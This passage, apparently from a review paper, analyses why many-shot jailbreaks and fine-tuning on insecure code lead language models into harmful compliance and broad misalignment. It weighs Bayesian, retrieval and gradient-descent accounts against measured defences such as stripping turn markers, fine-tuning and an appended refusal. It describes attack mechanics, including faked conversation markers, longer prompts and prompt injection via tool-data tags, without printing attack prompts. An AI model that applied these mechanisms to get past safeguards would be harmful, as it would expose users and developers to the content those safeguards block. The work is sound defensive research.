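Framing also matters in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found no comparable misalignment when they trained models on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example for teaching. They suggest that the misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, while training on instruction–response pairs made from the same content did. These results are also consistent with implicit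 gradient descent, which implies that prompts and fine-tuning should have similar effects, but it doesn't by itself explain why framing matters in either case.

The retrieval account can also predict the gap if the key includes who is speaking. When the model starts the assistant's next answer, its attention heads would then retrieve from the assistant's earlier answers and not from documents. Such a key is plausible, but this counts as a prediction only if proponents specify the key before the experiment.

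Real assistant turns are a problem for both accounts because they had almost no effect without an instruction. On the Bayesian account, they should be the best evidence about the assistant's persona, and on the retrieval account, they should be the best match for a key that encodes the speaker. A proponent of the Bayesian account could reply that a text with an open slot is evidence about which character to play, while a real conversation leaves the usual assistant persona in place. A proponent of retrieval could say that the key encodes "part of a pattern to continue" rather than "spoken by the assistant". Both changes fit the data, but they would be made after seeing the results.

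A function vector for reckless advice could carry the behaviour to unrelated questions without matching them to the examples, so it explains the breadth of the effect better than similarity does. But this account would also have to explain why a model builds the vector from demonstrations and not from the same questions and answers labelled as negative examples.

### Evidence from inside the models

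A speaker key requires an internal record of who said what. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found one in Qwen3-32B. They used conversations in which the user and assistant took turns describing people, and trained simple classifiers to read the descriptions from the model's activations. One set of directions in the activations encoded what the current speaker had said in earlier turns. The same directions worked whether the user or the assistant was speaking, so the model marks earlier statements as coming from the current speaker rather than from the assistant.

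That would be a convenient key for retrieval, but a classifier's ability to read information doesn't show that the model uses it. Bogdan and Lindsey themselves report that a description of the previous person was readable at later tokens, yet the model didn't use that copy to answer direct questions about the person.

The model's record of who is speaking may also be unreliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when researchers put text in an assistant's style inside tool-data tags, the models' activations still represented it as 85–98% assistant. If the same is true of Gemini, this could explain why it treated tool results like its own replies. But a speaker key would then be less able to explain why documents containing the assistant's exact words had no effect.

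The best causal evidence for a persona comes from fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before training it on bad data. Removing these directions throughout training lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the model without training it on the bad data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so they may not be specific to its spread to unrelated questions.

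Liu and colleagues tried something similar with examples in the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a direction that was strongly active only when the prompt contained both harmful content and an instruction to continue it. Pushing against this direction lowered misalignment from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but the effect was no clearer than that of control directions. Pushing along it also lowered misalignment, to 9.4%. They conclude that the direction accompanies the behaviour but may not cause it.

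Nobody has yet traced the attention heads involved. Gao and Gao's method of moving keys and values separately could help. Researchers could run the model once with the harmful answers presented as documents and once with them presented as demonstrations, then copy the keys at those answers from the first run into the second. If misalignment fell along with attention to those answers, the framing would be acting through retrieval. If attention stayed the same and misalignment still depended on a persona direction at the query, that would support the Bayesian account. The main obstacle is that outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Gemini and Grok, which showed the clearest effects.

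## Defences as tests of the accounts

An account of why harmful examples work should also predict which defences will stop them, and how long the prompt can get before each defence fails. If harmful examples shift the model's belief, training can lower that belief's starting odds or change what the examples are evidence of. If the model copies mainly from recent examples, a refusal near the end of the prompt should protect it better than one at the start.

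### What ordinary safety training changed

Anil and colleagues fitted their power law at several points during ordinary supervised and reinforcement training. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so the harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. Neither lowered the exponent, so adding examples still helped the attack as much as before.

A higher intercept only delays the failure, because more examples can offset it. A delay may be enough for a model with a short context window, but the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, a factor of 2,500. To cancel that growth at an exponent of 0.5, training would have to make the intercept 50 times as large. Anil and colleagues therefore want defences that bring the exponent close to zero or raise the floor K. Their training didn't noticeably move K either.

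More than one account fits this result. In the voting account described earlier, which compares votes with a fixed refusal weight B, a larger B raises the curve in long prompts without changing its slope. In the Bayesian account, a lower prior has the same effect once the harmful answer has become likely.

Arora and colleagues used their Bayesian law to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviour, but the fitted probability of the harmful task still levelled off at a high value after enough examples. They conclude that post-training made the behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from the prompt.

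Part of this conclusion follows from the formula. If a harmful example is more probable under complying than under refusing, the law predicts that the probability of complying will approach 1 with enough examples, whatever the prior. The data can show only whether this happens within the prompt lengths tested. The law also fits poorly on harmful requests, which makes its estimates of the prior less reliable for the requests that matter most.

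Heavier training may change what a model has learned as well as its prior. Arora and colleagues further trained the small transformers from their artificial test on only one of the five processes. Past a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to that process, and larger models needed more training before this happened. The models also got worse at predicting the other four processes. Preference training changed what the models had learned about all five, and every scaling law fitted less well as preference training continued.

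### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues also trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them on attacks with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family gave the same result.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They combined two defences. One removes the special markers of user and assistant turns from user input, so that a fake conversation can't look exactly like a real one. The other fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, attacks followed by a proper answer, and some number sequences to preserve in-context learning.

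The table gives the percentage of appropriate answers to the longest attacks, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the slope of the curve. A negative slope means that adding examples makes the harmful answer more likely. The first set of harmful requests and the insults come from sources used in training, while the other two sets are new.

| Attack | Untuned | Untuned, markers removed | Fine-tuned | Slope, untuned with markers removed | Slope, fine-tuned |
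|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | −0.013 | +0.001 |

Removing the markers was enough to stop nearly all the harmful answers in three of the four sets. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to interpret unfamiliar markers, so a stronger model might benefit less. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the markers changed only the intercept in Claude 2.0.

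Fine-tuning flattened the slope here but not in the earlier work. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to their training data, in which half the attacks used made-up markers. Without those markers, the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Length is another plausible reason. Their training attacks had up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults, and no test attack had more than 48 examples. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as any in their own training data, which is a much harder test.

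### What a flat slope can show

A lower prior can flatten the measured slope without weakening the evidence from the examples. Suppose that evidence is 0.693 × √N nats for N examples, as in the earlier belief-model example. The table shows what happens between 4 and 48 examples if training changes only the prior.

| Prior log-odds of complying | −log P after 4 examples | −log P after 48 examples | Slope on logarithmic axes | Examples needed for even odds |
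|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.9 | 5.5 | 2.2 | −0.37 | About 100 |
| −20 | 18.6 | 15.2 | −0.08 | About 830 |

The second curve looks almost flat, but the model would still give harmful answers if the prompt were long enough. Near-zero slopes over 48 examples are therefore weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery's measure makes this harder to check because it averages over every token of a harmful answer. A change in the tendency to refuse would show up mainly in the first few tokens.

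A lower prior can't produce the clearly positive slope on the second set of harmful requests. There, each added harmful example made another harmful answer less likely, so training must have changed how the model uses the examples. Neither account predicted this change. In Bayesian terms, the model may have learned to treat a list of harmful answers as evidence of an attack that it should refuse. In a lookup account, the model may still find the matching examples but no longer copy their answers.

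The slope on the first set stayed negative even after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would start to appear at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the length they could test.

### The cost to ordinary in-context learning

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested whether their defence damaged ordinary in-context learning, as it should if that learning and the behaviour the defence blocks depend on the same circuits. They gave the models up to 64 examples in which each digit in a row of ones and zeros was labelled odd or even, and the models had to infer the task without instructions. The tuned model did as well as the untuned one. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation benchmark was not significantly different.

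In long, harmless conversations, two AI judges comparing the models' answers side by side preferred the untuned model's 52–59% of the time and the tuned model's only 18–23%. The tuned model had lost some of the original's explanatory style, but its answers were just as appropriate when judged one at a time.

This counts against the strongest version of the shared-circuit argument, which says that blocking the attack must also block in-context learning. A weaker version could still be true, in which the same heads retrieve both kinds of example but later parts of the model process them differently. Testing one simple labelling task also can't show that every kind of in-context learning survived.

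Ackerman and Panickssery had less success using activation steering to strengthen the model's distinction between the user's text and its own. They tried several directions. Weak steering had no effect on the attack, and strong steering also disrupted normal use of the prompt. If the attack depended on a separate signal for who is speaking, changing that signal should have helped, but they may not have found the right direction.

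### One refusal at the end of the prompt

The defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* adds one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's query. It does not change the model's weights. The next table gives the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with 32 harmful examples, for two public sets of harmful requests.

| Place of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
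|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the query | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The weak result at the start of the prompt agrees with an earlier test by Anil and colleagues. They put refusals before an attack with 205 examples, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. A warning isn't a demonstration, so a defence at the end of a prompt needn't work by example.

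When the refusal came after the query, the attack's success rate also stayed low as the number of examples grew from 32 to 256, at no more than about 4% in any of the four models tested. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples some of the undefended rates correspond to, but it reports this result consistently. The result is a sharper test than position alone because the accounts differ on whether one refusal can remain effective as the number of harmful examples grows.

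| Account | Does the refusal's position matter? | Does one refusal still work against 256 harmful examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with equal evidence from each example | No | No, unless a refusal is overwhelming evidence |
| Implicit gradient descent, all examples added together | No | No, unless its step is far larger than the others |
| Implicit gradient descent, one example at a time | Yes, if later steps partly undo earlier ones | Yes, on the same condition |
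| Vote with a recency term | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes |

The recency vote correctly predicts the direction of both effects but not their sizes. With the discount of 0.85 per step from the illustration for mixed prompts, a refusal in last place gets 15% of the weight against either 32 or 256 harmful examples. Its effect would therefore be about the same in both cases, but the model would refuse only if its trained tendency to refuse supplied the rest of the weight needed. A refusal in the middle of 32 harmful examples would get about 1% of the weight, which is too little to explain why attack success fell by a third.

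The comparison also changes two things at once, because the last position is both the most recent and the only one after the query. Testing a refusal placed just before the query would separate them. If recency explains the effect, that refusal should work almost as well, but it might work much less well if the model treats the final refusal as a fresh reminder. The defence also reduced success to zero against two attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation and don't rely on a list of harmful examples. So it may be a general cue to refuse that has little to do with cancelling particular demonstrations.

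The extra example did little harm to ordinary use. Llama's score on arithmetic word problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point. The model evidently still answers harmless questions.

### Whether drifting activations show hidden fine-tuning

The idea for this defence came from the claim that harmful examples act like malicious fine-tuning. The researchers put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful query and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They plotted these in two dimensions chosen to capture the main differences between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activations moved steadily from the harmful region to the harmless one as the number of examples grew, along a nearly straight path.

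This drift is evidence that the model's handling of the query changes gradually, but every account predicts something like it. The activations would shift if the model grew more confident that the assistant answers anything, and also if attention heads copied more and more compliance from earlier answers.

The mathematical argument doesn't close the gap. One part uses the identity from Dherin and colleagues, which holds for every prompt. The other part assumes the equivalence it is meant to prove, because it defines the activation after reading the examples as the activation after a step of gradient descent on them. The formula also divides the combined step by the number of examples, so sixteen similar examples should move the activation no further than one. The drift would grow with the prompt only if the step size grew too.

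The researchers also describe the refusal as correcting the activation at the harmful query, but the causal mask prevents an example placed after the query from changing anything there. Such an example can only affect the positions that follow, where the model writes its answer.

They say a single refusal has a strong effect because it produces a much larger gradient than the harmful examples do, but they don't measure these gradients. If gradient size were the whole explanation, the refusal should also have worked well at the start of the prompt.

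A direct test would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same harmful examples, then compare its activations and answers with those of the original model given the examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison on harmless tasks and found evidence against the equivalence. The appended refusal could be a good defence even if this explanation of it is wrong.

### Heads that favour refusal or continuation

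Some attention heads may supply the refusal term that Gao and Gao's lookup formula lacks. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied two chat models with seven billion parameters, using a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. They switched off influential heads one at a time, and called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often and a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

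Sorting heads by their effect on an attack guarantees that the two groups will seem opposed on that attack. Better evidence comes from steering the model towards refusal with both groups and testing it on other sets of harmful requests. On one of these sets, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 11% in Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5. Steering with random heads lowered it only to 24% in Llama 2 and 30% in Qwen2.5.

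The safety heads mainly helped Llama 2 recognise that a request was harmful, but mainly helped Qwen2.5 refuse. A retrieval account with a single "refusal" term could therefore be right about the overall balance in both models but wrong about the mechanism in one.

Deng and colleagues didn't test many-shot prompts, so it isn't known whether their continuation heads include the heads that copy from demonstrations. Researchers could measure the output of the continuation heads and the safety heads as harmful examples are added to the prompt. If only the continuation heads' output grew, the safety heads would act like the fixed weight B in the vote. Training that strengthened the safety heads would then raise the intercept without changing the exponent, as in Claude 2.0.

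### How current models fare

The 2024 success rates come mostly from Claude 2.0 and don't describe the assistants people use now. Later models already resisted the attack better in the tests of the appended refusal. With no defence and 32 harmful examples, the attack succeeded on HarmBench about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Longer prompts still made the attack somewhat more effective, and with 256 examples it succeeded 12.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V3. These models are now old as well, but in more recent tests by Zhang and colleagues, harmful examples still raised compliance in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

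Developers' own reports don't fill the gap. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists tests with single harmful requests, longer conversations and automated attackers, but none called many-shot jailbreaking. The model gave harmless responses to 94.7% of single harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.5% with the one used on Anthropic's website. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

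Good results on single requests can't replace a many-shot test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the security vendor Cisco, found that closed frontier models ranked differently on single requests than on longer conversations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk about testing models with their developers, Davies reports that testers still found jailbreaks in every frontier model they tried, although finding them had become much harder.

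Fable 5.1 also has classifiers that block some dangerous exchanges regardless of what the model would have answered. A deployed system can therefore resist an attack even if harmful examples influence its model as much as before. To find out whether the old curves still apply, developers would need to measure how the probability of a harmful answer changes with the number of examples, both with the classifiers off and with them on.
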